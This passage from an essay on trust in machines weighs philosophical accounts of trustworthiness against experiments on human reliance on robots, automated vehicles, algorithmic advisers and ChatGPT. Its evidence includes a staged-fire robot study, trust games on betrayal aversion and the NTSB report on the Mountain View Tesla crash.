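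Kelp and Simion also doubt that Nyrup's alternative does better. If the social function of the recommender is to suggest watchable content, it may fulfil that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Nyrup suggests that we might define social practices as patterns of behaviour that benefit everyone or let people hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion answer that the recommender might then not belong to a social practice, so the norms of social practices would not apply to it. If moral norms applied to anything that plays a human-like role, they would also apply to the machines that replaced factory workers, which Kelp and Simion find implausible. They prefer to say that moral norms govern how people use and modify the recommender, and do not affect how trustworthy it is.

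The example of the factory machines is less decisive than they suggest. Saying that a robotic arm should not crush the technician beside it need not mean that the arm has moral duties, just as saying that a heart should pump blood does not mean that the heart has them. Nyrup could treat his norms as standards for assessing the machine, with people responsible for ensuring it meets them. He would still have to explain which roles are sufficiently human-like and which norms apply to them, which his proposal does not settle.

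The gang member example also shows that Kelp and Simion's reply leaves out the person who is trusting, because it mentions only the trustee and the task. The boss can trust the gang member to carry out the killing, but the victim cannot trust him at all. Similarly, an advertiser may have good reason to trust the recommender to keep people watching, but a viewer who wants to learn about vaccines has no good reason to trust it. Kelp and Simion can reply that the viewer is concerned with a different task, for which the recommender is not trustworthy. That is right, but she can reach this answer only after working out which of the system's functions serve her. The taxi passenger may most need to know whether the car's function is to take her home cheaply or to earn as much as possible on the way.

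### A separate kind of trust

Another option is to define trust in machines separately, as more than reliance but less than trust between people. *Trust in Medical AI*, a paper on diabetes apps, distinguishes trust among humans from trust involving both humans and AI. Both share a core of reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and an analysis of the risks and vulnerability involved, but they differ in their ethical dimensions. The distinction is meant to answer the objection that calling a machine trustworthy attributes human characteristics to it.

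On this approach, the passenger can have the machine kind of trust in the taxi if she relies on it, is vulnerable to it, and the relevant ethical principles are observed. The ethical condition distinguishes this trust from relying on a lift in an empty building. But a car does not adhere to principles as a person does, so the approach must specify whether the condition applies to the car's behaviour or the company's conduct. If it applies to the company, the view comes close to Nickel's, but if it applies to the car, the view needs a theory of what the car should do, and Simion and Kelp disagree with Nyrup about that.

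A sceptic such as Ryan could accept this whole description and call it "reliance under ethical safeguards". The dispute would then be partly about the word "trust", since both sides would agree about what the car can do, what the passenger expects and whom she can blame. They might still disagree about how she should react if the car failed. On an agent-centred account, she would be mistaken to resent the car itself, however carefully its makers had followed ethical principles. Nguyen thinks a sharp reaction to the car can be appropriate if she had made it part of how she gets around, even though she could not reasonably accuse it of wronging her.

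## Studies in which people face danger with a machine

If people can trust only when they have something to lose, a volunteer who rates a machine while nothing depends on it may be reporting something other than trust. According to Hösterey, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on trust in automation under risk, mistakes had no consequences for participants in many studies of the subject. A smaller group of researchers has tried to put people in danger or make them feel they are in danger.

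### How many studies include vulnerability

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers on experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system, a robot or an automated vehicle. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and between them they used 11 definitions. All 11 treated trust as an attitude and eight mentioned positive expectations, but only three mentioned vulnerability. However, more than half of the 22 papers used one of those three, which include the definitions by Lee and See and by Mayer and colleagues.

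*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) cites Lee and See's definition of trust, which mentions vulnerability, but participants in its experiment could lose only points from a running score. The 80 participants used a web browser and had 20 seconds to search a grid for odd circles while a program searched the same grid. The program then reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had found. After each of 63 rounds, participants rated the statement "I trust the autonomous searcher" from 1 to 9. Someone who accepts the argument that trust needs risk can say that these ratings mostly express an opinion of how well the program counts.

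Vereschak and colleagues suggest the word "confidence" for cases without vulnerability. In their example, a patient with a mild illness who accepts a safe treatment is confident in the doctor's suggestion, while a patient with a serious illness who accepts a treatment that could do severe harm trusts it. (Luhmann uses "confidence" differently, to include serious dangers that people ignore.) By Vereschak and colleagues' standard, some published findings about trust in AI are about confidence. Those findings may still be useful, since a passenger's confidence in a taxi affects whether she gets in, but they may not hold when she has more to lose.

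Anyone who defines trust as willingness can defend some of the ratings people give when they are in no danger. A person at a desk may already be willing to ride in a driverless taxi tomorrow, and can truthfully say so. This defence works for machines she might one day depend on, but it does little for a program that counts circles, because she will never have to depend on it for anything that matters.

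When nothing is at stake, behaviour is even harder to interpret than ratings. A volunteer who thinks poorly of a machine may still follow all its advice, because checking it takes effort and being wrong has no consequences for her.

### A staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) ran an early experiment that tried to make people believe they were in serious danger. Each volunteer first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task and saw how it behaved. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the volunteer chose whether to follow the robot's instructions.

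One of the researchers told CBS News that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, quotes the researchers as saying that the only way they found to stop people from following was to have the robot make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it in the wrong direction, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

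The researchers thought that people saw the robot as an authority, and that people tend to assume robots know more than they do. They also considered that the volunteers might have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. If the volunteers had guessed that the fire was fake, they were not vulnerable, so the experiment did not test trust. If they were being polite, they relied on the robot without trusting it. Deferring to authority is closer to trust, but people also obey authorities they distrust. The experiment recorded what people did, which is compatible with all of these explanations.

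The experiment cannot show how much the danger itself mattered either. CBS News reports that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, but this may be partly because the robot was simulated rather than physical.

Whether it is rational to rely more on a faulty guide when more is at stake depends on the alternatives. By Snijders and Keren's inequality, the less a person can expect without trusting, the lower the chance of success she needs in order to trust. Suppose a safe escape is worth 100 and being led astray is worth 0. If finding her own way out is worth 80, she should follow the robot only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If smoke reduces the value of finding her own way to 30, she should follow even a robot that is right 40% of the time. This would not justify following the robot if a volunteer could easily have left by the door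 she came in through.

Two studies that described danger in a story instead of staging it also suggest that alternatives matter. Perkins and colleagues (2010) had people plan a route with automated help and told some of them about hazards on the road. Those who expected more danger relied on the automation less. Lyons and Stokes (2012) gave people an automated tool and a human adviser for a military navigation task, and people relied more on the tool when an attack was more likely. But the adviser gave no reasons, and in the dangerous condition his advice always contradicted the record of earlier attacks. People may have relied more on the tool because the adviser seemed unreliable.

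### More danger with the same automation

A staged fire adds noise and hurry as well as danger. Hösterey and Onnasch developed a virtual-reality task in which they could change the danger alone. Participants wear a headset and play an operator on another planet. They travel in a capsule to a tall mast where a cloud of data has frozen, walk out along a ramp and reset the cloud by hand. Six kinds of atmosphere can damage the ramp, and each requires participants to coat it with the right alloy. If they get this wrong, the ramp starts to crack, and if they do not hurry back, they fall for a second and a half before the scene turns white. The researchers vary the danger by setting the ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground.

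In the first experiment with this task, 65 people worked at both heights with an automated aid that diagnosed the atmosphere. For 31 of them, the aid only narrowed the six harmful kinds to three, so they had to check at least two instrument readings themselves. For the other 34, it named the atmosphere and the ingredients of the alloy. These people could walk straight out, although the experimenters had told them to verify the diagnosis for their own safety. Both aids were always right, but nobody told the participants.

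People rated the high ramp as riskier, so the manipulation worked. Their stated trust in the aid did not differ between the two heights, either on a standard questionnaire or on a scale from 0 to 100%. However, people with the complete diagnosis checked more of the readings on the high ramp and took longer over the task, about 43 seconds on average compared with 39 on the low one. Their checking declined over the session, but much less on the high ramp than on the low one. Even at 70 metres, they skipped more readings than the people who had to check.

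The wager model predicts this divergence. In the earlier taxi example, the effort of watching the road counted as a loss of 5 for the passenger, and watching caught four out of five failures. Suppose she puts the chance of a safe ride at 95%. If she would lose 100 in a mishap, watching saves her 4 on average and is not worth the effort. If she would lose 200, watching saves her 8 and is worth it. Her opinion of the taxi is the same in both cases. Similarly, a longer drop gives participants a reason to check but no reason to expect more mistakes from the aid.

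Whether danger reduced trust in this experiment therefore depends on how trust is defined. Gambetta defines it as a level of probability, and nothing suggests that this changed. Lee and See define it as an attitude, and the questionnaires detected no change in that either. By Loi and colleagues' measure, trust fell, because people monitored more while the aid seemed just as reliable and a failure would have been worse.

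Early in the session, people with the complete diagnosis reported less trust in their aid than people with the partial one, yet they checked fewer readings. Inferring trust from checking would therefore have ranked the groups in the wrong order. This mismatch probably arose because the partial diagnosis gave people no choice about checking, so their checking revealed little about their trust.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of trust. The researchers excluded three people who never checked a reading, because their behaviour was so far from the average. Those three may have relied on the aid more than anyone else. The participants also knew that they could not be hurt and could take off the headset at any time. Other studies have found that virtual heights produce physical and psychological reactions similar to those at real heights, so participants did risk a fright. But a pilot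 risks much more than that, and a person might risk a fright by relying on an aid that she would never trust with her life.

### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

If trust explains why people rely more on better machines, a more reliable machine should raise their trust, and the higher trust should raise their reliance. This pattern is called mediation. Chancey and colleagues (2017) told some participants that poor performance would lengthen the session without extra pay. Stated trust mediated the effect of the automation's reliability on compliance for these participants, but not for those who faced no such penalty. Bustamante (2009), who did not vary risk, found that a system's errors affected people's behavior, but not through their stated trust.

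Hösterey's later experiment in virtual reality had a similar result. One of the trust measures he tested, a single question, linked the aid's reliability to people's behaviour, but only when they were at risk. He concludes that trust measures need risk to predict behaviour, and that even then they are a limited substitute for observing what people do. Because only one measure showed the link, the result could be partly luck, but its agreement with Chancey and colleagues' finding makes that less likely.

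This is the best experimental support for putting stakes into trust studies, but it does not prove that trust is absent without stakes. People on the low ramp may have trusted the aid just as much but had no occasion to act on that trust, just as honest and dishonest people behave alike when there is nothing to steal. The results show that researchers should not use ratings from a safe laboratory to predict what people will do in danger.

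### Danger on the road

On the road, danger and reliability are harder to separate. When other vehicles behave erratically, a crash becomes more likely, and the automation may also be less able to handle the situation. In *No Risk No Trust*, a study of highly automated driving, Li and colleagues (2019) distinguished the risk people see in the driving situation from the risk they see in their relationship with the automation. In the first experiment, which used nine driving scenarios, participants judged risk by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. The second experiment varied the danger of the situation and what participants read about the system beforehand. Participants reported the most trust when the situation was low in risk and they had read that the system was highly reliable.

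Unlike the operators' stated trust on the ramp, the drivers' stated trust varied with the situation. The two results are compatible if people's ratings depend on how likely they think the machine is to succeed. Drivers had good reason to doubt the car in abnormal traffic, but the height was no reason for operators to doubt the aid.

A study on real roads complicates this explanation. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla with driving support that they had to supervise. Neither the driving conditions nor conflicts between driver and system affected stated trust in the automation. Drivers rated their trust in the situation 8.2% higher than their trust in the automation, which Stapel and colleagues attribute to drivers' confidence in their own driving. This confidence may also explain why the conditions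 made no difference, since a driver who expects to catch the car's mistakes depends on it less.

Stapel and colleagues also tested whether physiological measurements could detect perceived risk that people do not report. Skin conductance gave the clearest signal, but it differed noticeably from its normal level in fewer than half of the types of risky event. A computer program trained on the physiological data could not identify individual risky moments. On this evidence, researchers cannot yet replace questions about risk with a sensor on the driver's finger.

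None of these experiments put anyone in a driverless taxi. The aid on the ramp never made a mistake, and the driver of the Corolla stayed in charge. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't steer, so she has less opportunity to protect herself. She also has less reason to think she needs to, because the car may fail only after hundreds of good rides.

### The crash at Mountain View

Accident investigators can study people whose lives were at stake. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, while its driver was using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Autopilot steered the car out of its lane into the paved wedge between the highway and a left-hand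 exit. The car hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour, and the driver, a 38-year-old software engineer, died of his injuries.

The car's records show that Autopilot was on for the last 19 minutes of the trip. Over the whole trip, the car detected no turning force from the driver's hands on the wheel for 34.4% of the time that Autopilot was active, and it detected none in the last six seconds before the crash. He did not brake or steer away. A game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the phone's data use in the 11 minutes before the crash was consistent with online play. The same game had been active while Autopilot was on during his drive to work on each of the four previous mornings.

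The records have gaps even as evidence of behaviour. The car senses force on the wheel, so it might not register a hand that rested there without turning it. The phone's logs do not show whether he was holding it. His wife told investigators that he never played games while driving, but even people who know someone well can be wrong about what he relies on.

The NTSB concluded that the driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and because of his "overreliance" on Autopilot. The evidence supports "overreliance" if the word means that he left more to the system than it could safely handle. The NTSB also says that the car's poor monitoring of drivers encouraged his "complacency", but that is a state of mind, and the logs alone are not enough to establish it.

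The best evidence of his attitude suggests the opposite. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same interchange. The car's data show that Autopilot steered left that morning, apparently near the same spot, and that he corrected it within two seconds. They also show a similar correction three weeks earlier. He therefore knew that the system could fail there, and he had been ready to correct it at least twice.

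Several states of mind would fit what he did on the last morning. He may have trusted Autopilot in general and lost track of where he was. He may have distrusted it at that interchange but trusted himself to look up in time, as he had before. Or the game may have absorbed him so much that he had no attitude to the car at that moment. If trust means not checking, he trusted the car in all three cases. By Lee and See's definition, he may not have trusted it to pass that interchange, even though he relied on it to do so.

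The crash also shows that real danger does not always make people check. In the virtual-reality experiment, the high ramp made people more careful, but it felt less risky by the end of a single session. The driver at Mountain View had owned his car for about four months and passed the interchange several times a week. One fatal crash cannot show that familiarity made him less careful. The NTSB investigated him only after he crashed, and its report does not include drivers who knew the road as well and kept watching.

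## Experiments that replace a human trustee with a machine

The machines in those studies could fail people but had nothing to gain by it, whereas human trustees sometimes do. A taxi driver can take a longer route to raise the fare, and his passenger may mind this more than if a driverless taxi took the same route because of an error in its map. If trust were only a bet, she would find two rides with the same odds and payoffs equally attractive, whoever or whatever decided the outcome. Economists have tested this prediction with games in which a person decides the outcome for some players and a device decides it for others.

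### A bet on a stranger

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) paired strangers for a single round of a trust game. The trustor can take a sure $10, which also gives the trustee $10, or she can trust him by letting him choose how the round ends. He can then honour her trust, which gives them $15 each, or betray it, which gives her $8 and him $22. He therefore wants her to trust him, but once she does, he earns $7 more by betraying her.

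The same payoffs could describe the passenger's journey home. The bus is worth 10 to her, a taxi that takes the direct route is worth 15, and a taxi that takes the long way is worth 8. Let p be the probability that the driver is honest. If she cares only about her average payoff, she breaks even when

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10

This gives 7p = 2, so p is 2/7, or about 0.286. Snijders and Keren's inequality gives the same threshold.

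Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each trustor for her minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of meeting an honest trustee at which she would trust. The trustees wrote down what they would do, and the experimenters calculated the share who would honour trust. If that share was at least as large as a trustor's minimum, her own trustee's decision determined her payoff. Otherwise, she got the sure $10.

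This procedure gives her no reason to misstate her minimum. Suppose she would accept any chance of 40% or more. If she writes 60% and the share is 50%, she misses a gamble she wanted. If she writes 20% and the share is 30%, she has to take a gamble she did not want.

Other participants faced the same payoffs, but a marble drawn from a bowl replaced the trustee's decision. In one version, the risky dictator game, a second person still received $15 or $22 but made no decision. Another version had no second person. The bowl held 29 white marbles out of 100 because 9 of the 31 trustees in the trust game had honoured trust. Participants did not know this figure when they stated their minimums.

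The average minimum was 0.54 in the trust game, 0.32 in the risky dictator game and 0.37 for people playing alone. Only 25 to 31 people stated a minimum in each group, but the gap between 0.54 and 0.32 is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The averages in the two lotteries, 0.32 and 0.37, did not differ significantly, so concern about the other person's earnings probably does not explain the gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike being betrayed in itself, apart from the money they lose.

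Insisting on better odds cost these trustors only three cents on average. With 29% of trustees honest, trusting paid an average of $10.03 (0.29 × $15 + 0.71 × $8), and the sure payment was $10.

### The same game in six countries

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) ran the games with students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, and added the American results from 2004, for a total of 833 participants. The average minimum was 0.55 in the trust game and 0.40 in the risky dictator game. Bohnet and colleagues call the difference betrayal aversion, an unwillingness to accept a risk from a person's choice that one would accept from chance at the same odds and payoffs.

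| Country | Minimum when a person decides | Minimum when chance decides | Gap | Share of trustees who honoured trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 32% |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 29% |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 28% |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 35% |

People demanded better odds from a person than from chance in every country, but the gap was not statistically significant in Brazil or China. In China, only 21 people in each game stated the minimum odds they would accept, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect there. All the participants were students playing for small sums, so the study cannot show how far betrayal aversion extends beyond them.

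The Brazilian result is surprising at first because surveys consistently put Brazil among the least trusting countries. Bohnet and colleagues point out that people can be reluctant to trust because they expect others to be dishonest, as well as because they mind betrayal. A passenger who thinks most taxi drivers cheat may take the bus even if being cheated would bother her no more than a mapping error. Her minimum acceptable probability of getting an honest driver would be low, but she would think the actual probability was even lower.

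In Turkey, 46% of trustees were honest, so trusting earned an average of 11.22 points, compared with 10 for refusing. A trustor who insisted on at least a 60% chance of an honest trustee therefore gave up an average of 1.22 points to avoid the risk of betrayal.

### Other explanations for the gap

A trustee differs from a bowl of marbles in more ways than the ability to betray. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that trustors might dislike giving up control to another person, or judging a stranger's character and perhaps getting it wrong. They might also dislike owing a gain to someone's kindness. Each of these would raise the minimum in the trust game, and the data cannot separate them from a dislike of betrayal.

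As evidence for the betrayal explanation, Bohnet and Zeckhauser cite experiments in which employers paid for the chance to punish workers who had accepted a high wage and then shirked. An employer who merely disliked giving up control would have no reason to pay for this afterwards. The punishments show that people mind being betrayed once it has happened, but the prospect of betrayal may explain only part of the gap, and a dislike of giving up control could explain another part.

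Another possibility is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) cite experimental evidence that ambiguity aversion reduces trust. Bohnet and colleagues reply that ambiguity should not affect their measure, because the minimum is a cut-off and does not depend on what a trustor believes about the actual odds. That holds for someone who answers exactly as economic theory prescribes. But participants may have found an unknown share of honest strangers more unsettling than an unknown number in an envelope, and so written down a higher minimum.

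The question might also have led participants to apply different standards to people and marbles. The most common answer in the American trust game was 0.75, although a purely financial calculation gives 0.286. Some participants may have been stating how honest people ought to be before anyone trusts them, whereas they would have no similar view about how many marbles in a bowl ought to be white.

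According to *What you don't know won't hurt you*, a laboratory study of betrayal aversion, loss aversion could also contribute to such differences. Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. The two games had the same payoffs, but players may have experienced them differently. A trustor who thinks the trustee ought to give her $15 may experience $8 as a loss of $7, whereas someone who draws a black marble may compare her $8 with the $10 she turned down.

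### A machine that betrays as often as people do

Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, had people play a trust game with either a human trustee or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as human trustees. If 40% of human trustees honoured trust, the machine would honour it 40% of the time. But a trustor who lost money to the machine could not think that anyone had chosen to betray her.

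They found that changing the trustee did not change people's attitudes to ambiguity or their beliefs about how others would behave. Attitudes to ambiguity did affect trust, which supports the suspicion that they played a part in earlier experiments. But even with these attitudes and beliefs controlled for, people trusted humans less than the machine. This is better evidence for a separate aversion to betrayal than the marbles provide, because it takes account of the main rival explanation.

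Delle Foglie and colleagues also used FaceReader, a program that infers emotions from facial expressions, while trustors were making their decisions. It detected more anger towards human trustees than towards machines. People also scowl when they concentrate, so the program may have recorded some effort as anger. If the readings are right, people start to feel anger at a human trustee while they are still deciding whether to trust that person.

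Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, in *Trust in Humans and Robots: Economically Similar but Emotionally Different*, found that people can feel differently about human and robot trustees without treating them very differently when money is involved. This counts against a general rule that people trust humans less than machines, but it supports the narrower claim that people respond emotionally to who or what let them down.

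### Selfish advisers and careless ones

In the trust game, the trustee's decision is always deliberate, so the game cannot separate the risk of betrayal from the risk of an honest mistake. *Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues) separates the two risks in an experiment on financial advice. Kormylo's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill*, describes the design and results in detail.

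In one experiment, 275 participants recruited online traded a risky asset over a video call. In each round they either chose how much to invest or let an adviser choose for them. For some the adviser was an algorithm, and for others it was a business student who appeared on the call in professional dress. Both advisers gave the same advice, because the student submitted recommendations generated by the algorithm's rule. In a simulation, this rule earned 65% more than a group of volunteers earned by making their own decisions.

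After ten rounds, a third of the participants read that the adviser might occasionally over-invest out of self-interest, another third read that it might occasionally make an accidental error, and the rest read no warning. The table shows how often participants used the adviser in the next 30 rounds.

| Adviser | No warning | Warning of accidental error | Warning of self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
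| Human | 45.1% | 45.2% | 29.1% |
| Algorithm | 40.6% | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The warning of self-interest reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points but did not reduce use of the algorithm. The warning of accidental error did not reduce use of either. People were therefore avoiding the risk that the student would put his own interests first, rather than any risk that came from a human being.

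Answers to a questionnaire fit this interpretation. Participants rated their worry about feeling betrayed from 1 to 5. With the human adviser, the average was about 2.7 without a warning and 3.6 with the warning of self-interest. With the algorithm, it was about 3.1 without a warning and 2.8 with it.

Avoiding the human adviser cost participants money. Those who read that he might be self-interested earned $2.15 less than those who read no warning, and average earnings were $10.29. This estimate is uncertain (p = 0.07), but a second experiment, with 123 students and a different human adviser, found a loss of $2.13 (p = 0.003). The published version of *Till Tech Do Us Part* puts the loss at 20%.

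The second experiment also gives reason for some caution about the contrast between humans and algorithms. The warning lowered use of the human adviser from about 42% to 30%, a result that could more easily be due to chance than the one in the first experiment (p = 0.09). Students used the algorithm roughly 30% of the time without a warning, so the risk of betrayal removed the human adviser's advantage without making him much less popular than the algorithm.

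One objection is that participants may have expected a selfish adviser to lose them more money than a careless one. Kormylo designed the experiment so that neither warning implied a lower average return, but participants may not have believed this. However, the algorithm group read a similar warning and did not use their adviser any less. The objection therefore holds only if people expect more harm from a selfish human than from a selfish algorithm.

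They might well expect that, because it is hard to say what an algorithm's self-interest would be when it has no use for commissions or promotion. Some participants probably took the warning to mean that the algorithm had a fault, or that its owners profited from large trades. If so, the experiment compared a possible betrayal by a person with something those participants did not see as a betrayal by the algorithm. The result is still evidence of how people see algorithms, but it does not show that people would be untroubled by a machine's betrayal if they thought the machine capable of one.

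The human adviser also had a face and a voice, whereas the algorithm appeared only as a graphic. Kormylo acknowledges that seeing and hearing the adviser may have increased trust in the adviser and so made the thought of betrayal worse. Investors might also be more troubled by the thought of betrayal by an algorithm if it chatted with them about their plans.

### Robots that break promises

In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues made a robot behave in ways that would count as selfish or dishonest in a person. Each of the 44 participants started with $50 and lent a partner between $1 and $13 per round, which the partner used to earn money by collecting boxes in a virtual maze. The partner was a person for some participants and a small humanoid robot called NAO for others. Before each loan, the partner promised a return but could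 then send back less. The researchers had recorded the partner's play in advance.

In the third and fourth of the five rounds, the partner let the participant down. In one group it played badly, running into buildings and wandering off to places with no boxes. In another it played well but returned less than it had promised. In the last it mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings it could not share. These were failures of what Mayer and colleagues call ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. Participants got the same amount back in all three groups, so only the reason for the poor return differed.

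If people feel betrayed by humans but not by machines, the broken promise and the red boxes should have damaged trust in the human partner more than trust in the robot. Alarcon and colleagues predicted this for the red boxes, but found no such difference. Bad play lowered ratings of the partner's ability more than the other failures did, and none of these effects depended on whether the partner was a human or a robot. Over the rounds, however, participants lent more to the robot than to the human.

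The first result is weak evidence that people judge robots and humans alike. The experiment split 44 people into six groups of about seven, one for each combination of two kinds of partner and three kinds of failure, so it could have missed even a fairly large difference. The higher lending to the robot agrees with what Delle Foglie and colleagues found, but it may have another cause, since the robot stayed on the participant's desk while the human partner went to another room. Participants may also have wondered what a robot would do with the money it kept.

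Repeated play can distinguish a lasting aversion to betrayal from a mistaken first impression. *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who Is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?") describes an experiment in which 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some human and some AI. A program decided each trustee's responses, using a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% chance of returning something. The researchers analysed the participants' choices with a reinforcement learning model, which represents how people revise their expectations after each result.

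If people are suspicious of human trustees only because they misjudge the odds, their suspicion should fade as they see the results. If they dislike being betrayed, it should remain after they learn the odds. Kormylo's results are closer to the second pattern. The warning of self-interest reduced use of the human adviser by about 15 percentage points in the first ten rounds and by 16 in the last ten.

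Kormylo also suggests that participants were briefly averse to betrayal by the algorithm, because the difference between the two advisers was not statistically significant in the first ten rounds. The estimates give little support for this, since they imply that the warning changed use of the algorithm by less than one percentage point in those rounds.

### Equal beliefs and unequal choices

Economists can accommodate these findings without giving up the idea that trust is a kind of wager. Bohnet and colleagues give the trustor a utility of 1 for the good outcome, 0 for the bad outcome when chance produces it, and s for the sure payment. Her minimum acceptable probability in the lottery is then s. If betrayal makes the bad outcome worse by an amount b, her minimum in the trust game is

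(s + b) / (1 + b)

With the American averages, s is 0.32 and the minimum in the trust game is 0.54, so b is about 0.48. On this model, betrayal itself is about half as bad for the trustor as getting the bad outcome instead of the good one, which would be equivalent to losing roughly another $3. The experiments therefore count against treating trust as a wager over money alone, but not against treating it as a wager that also includes the pain of being betrayed.

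Agent-centred philosophers offer an explanation for the cost b. On their view, people demand better odds when they trust a stranger than when they draw from a bowl of marbles because only the stranger could betray them.

The experiments do not show that these philosophers are right about the meaning of "trust". In the study by Delle Foglie and colleagues, people had the same beliefs about the human and the machine but were less willing to depend on the human. By Gambetta's definition, they trusted both equally, because they thought both equally likely to honour trust. By the definition of Mayer and colleagues, at least as researchers usually apply it to machines, they trusted the machine more, because they were more willing to be vulnerable to it. On Hawley's account, they could trust or distrust only the human and merely relied on the machine, although more readily than on the human.

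The finding that people trust humans less than machines therefore depends on how trust is defined. A less disputable description is that people accept the same risk more readily from a machine than from a person who might betray them. Hawley could accept this description without changing her theory, and so could someone who thinks machines can literally be trusted.

### When the object is supposed to protect

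People also seem to fear betrayal by objects in some cases. Kormylo describes a 2003 study in which Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. The second air bag carried roughly half the risk, but only 32.6% of participants chose it. The results were similar for smoke alarms and vaccines.

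These choices were hypothetical, and people may have had the manufacturer in mind rather than the air bag. They may also have focused too much on the unusual way of dying and too little on the totals. Still, the result makes it harder to say that only people provoke a fear of betrayal. Kormylo suggests that the products provoked this fear because they were meant to protect people physically, and that algorithms with the same purpose might provoke it too.

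A driverless taxi does have the job of protecting its passenger. The financial experiments suggest that she might worry less about a padded fare from a machine than from a human driver. The air bag study suggests that she might worry more about a crash caused by the car's own software than about one with another cause. If she reacts as most of Koehler and Gershoff's participants did, she could turn down a driverless taxi that halves her risk of dying, because a small part of the remaining risk comes from the system meant to protect her. She might reasonably mind a betrayal more than an accident that costs her the same amount of money, but accepting twice the chance of being killed to avoid a betrayal is much harder to defend.

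## Surveys of what people attribute to machines and whether they trust them

A passenger who thinks a self-driving taxi has experiences and intentions might trust it more because it seems to understand her, or trust it less and fear betrayal because it might have plans of its own. The argument that only conscious agents can be trusted does not imply either reaction, because consciousness could be necessary for trust without being sufficient. Psychologists have recently used chatbots to study whether people who see a mind in a machine trust it more.

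### Attributed consciousness and taking advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, report an online study of 410 US adults. Each participant completed two tasks in random order. One was a 40-question quiz about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The researchers had in fact copied the advice from people who took the quiz earlier, which let them control its accuracy and format.

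In the other task, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. They then rated how capable it was of 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence (such as memory and planning) and ten related to experience (such as fear and happiness).

On the consciousness scale, 57% of participants chose a number above 1, allowing some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious. Ratings were generally low, with a median of 6 and an average of about 22 across the whole sample. Few participants firmly believed that ChatGPT is conscious, so the study is weak evidence about people who hold that belief about a chatbot. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

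ChatGPT's advice contradicted participants' first answers on 39% of questions, and they switched on 58% of those. Colombatto and colleagues compared how often each person switched with how much consciousness that person attributed to ChatGPT. The correlation (r) was −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that the two measures do not rise or fall together. This is too weak to establish that people who attribute more consciousness take less advice. But the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one, which is strong evidence that people who attributed more consciousness did not follow the advice more.

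People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent, however, took more of its advice. The evidence for this is strong, though the difference is moderate. Among people who attributed almost no experience to ChatGPT, someone who rated its intelligence at 80 would switch about nine percentage points more often than someone who rated it at 50. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took slightly less of its advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional adviser as volatile or biased. Ratings of consciousness rose with ratings of both intelligence and experience, so the opposite relations of those two ratings to advice-taking may have partly cancelled out.

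Earlier experiments found that people trust self-driving vehicles more if they have a name, a gender and a voice, even when these don't affect how well the vehicles drive. A voice might make a vehicle seem more intelligent, or seem to have feelings. Colombatto and colleagues' evidence makes apparent intelligence the more likely reason for the extra trust, at least when the task is factual.

### What people said and what they did

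When asked at the end of the study, participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they had not followed it more in the quiz. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people may say they trust ChatGPT but act more cautiously, and that researchers should therefore measure behaviour as well.

Part of this split may come from the questions rather than from a difference between what people say and what they do. Participants also rated their trust in ChatGPT on the countries quiz. This rating correlated only weakly with attributed consciousness (r = 0.11) but much more strongly with how often they switched (r = 0.58), so what people said about the quiz matched what they did in it fairly well. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has feelings may trust its advice about a quarrel with her sister, and so report more trust in general, without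 thinking it knows the population of Colombia.

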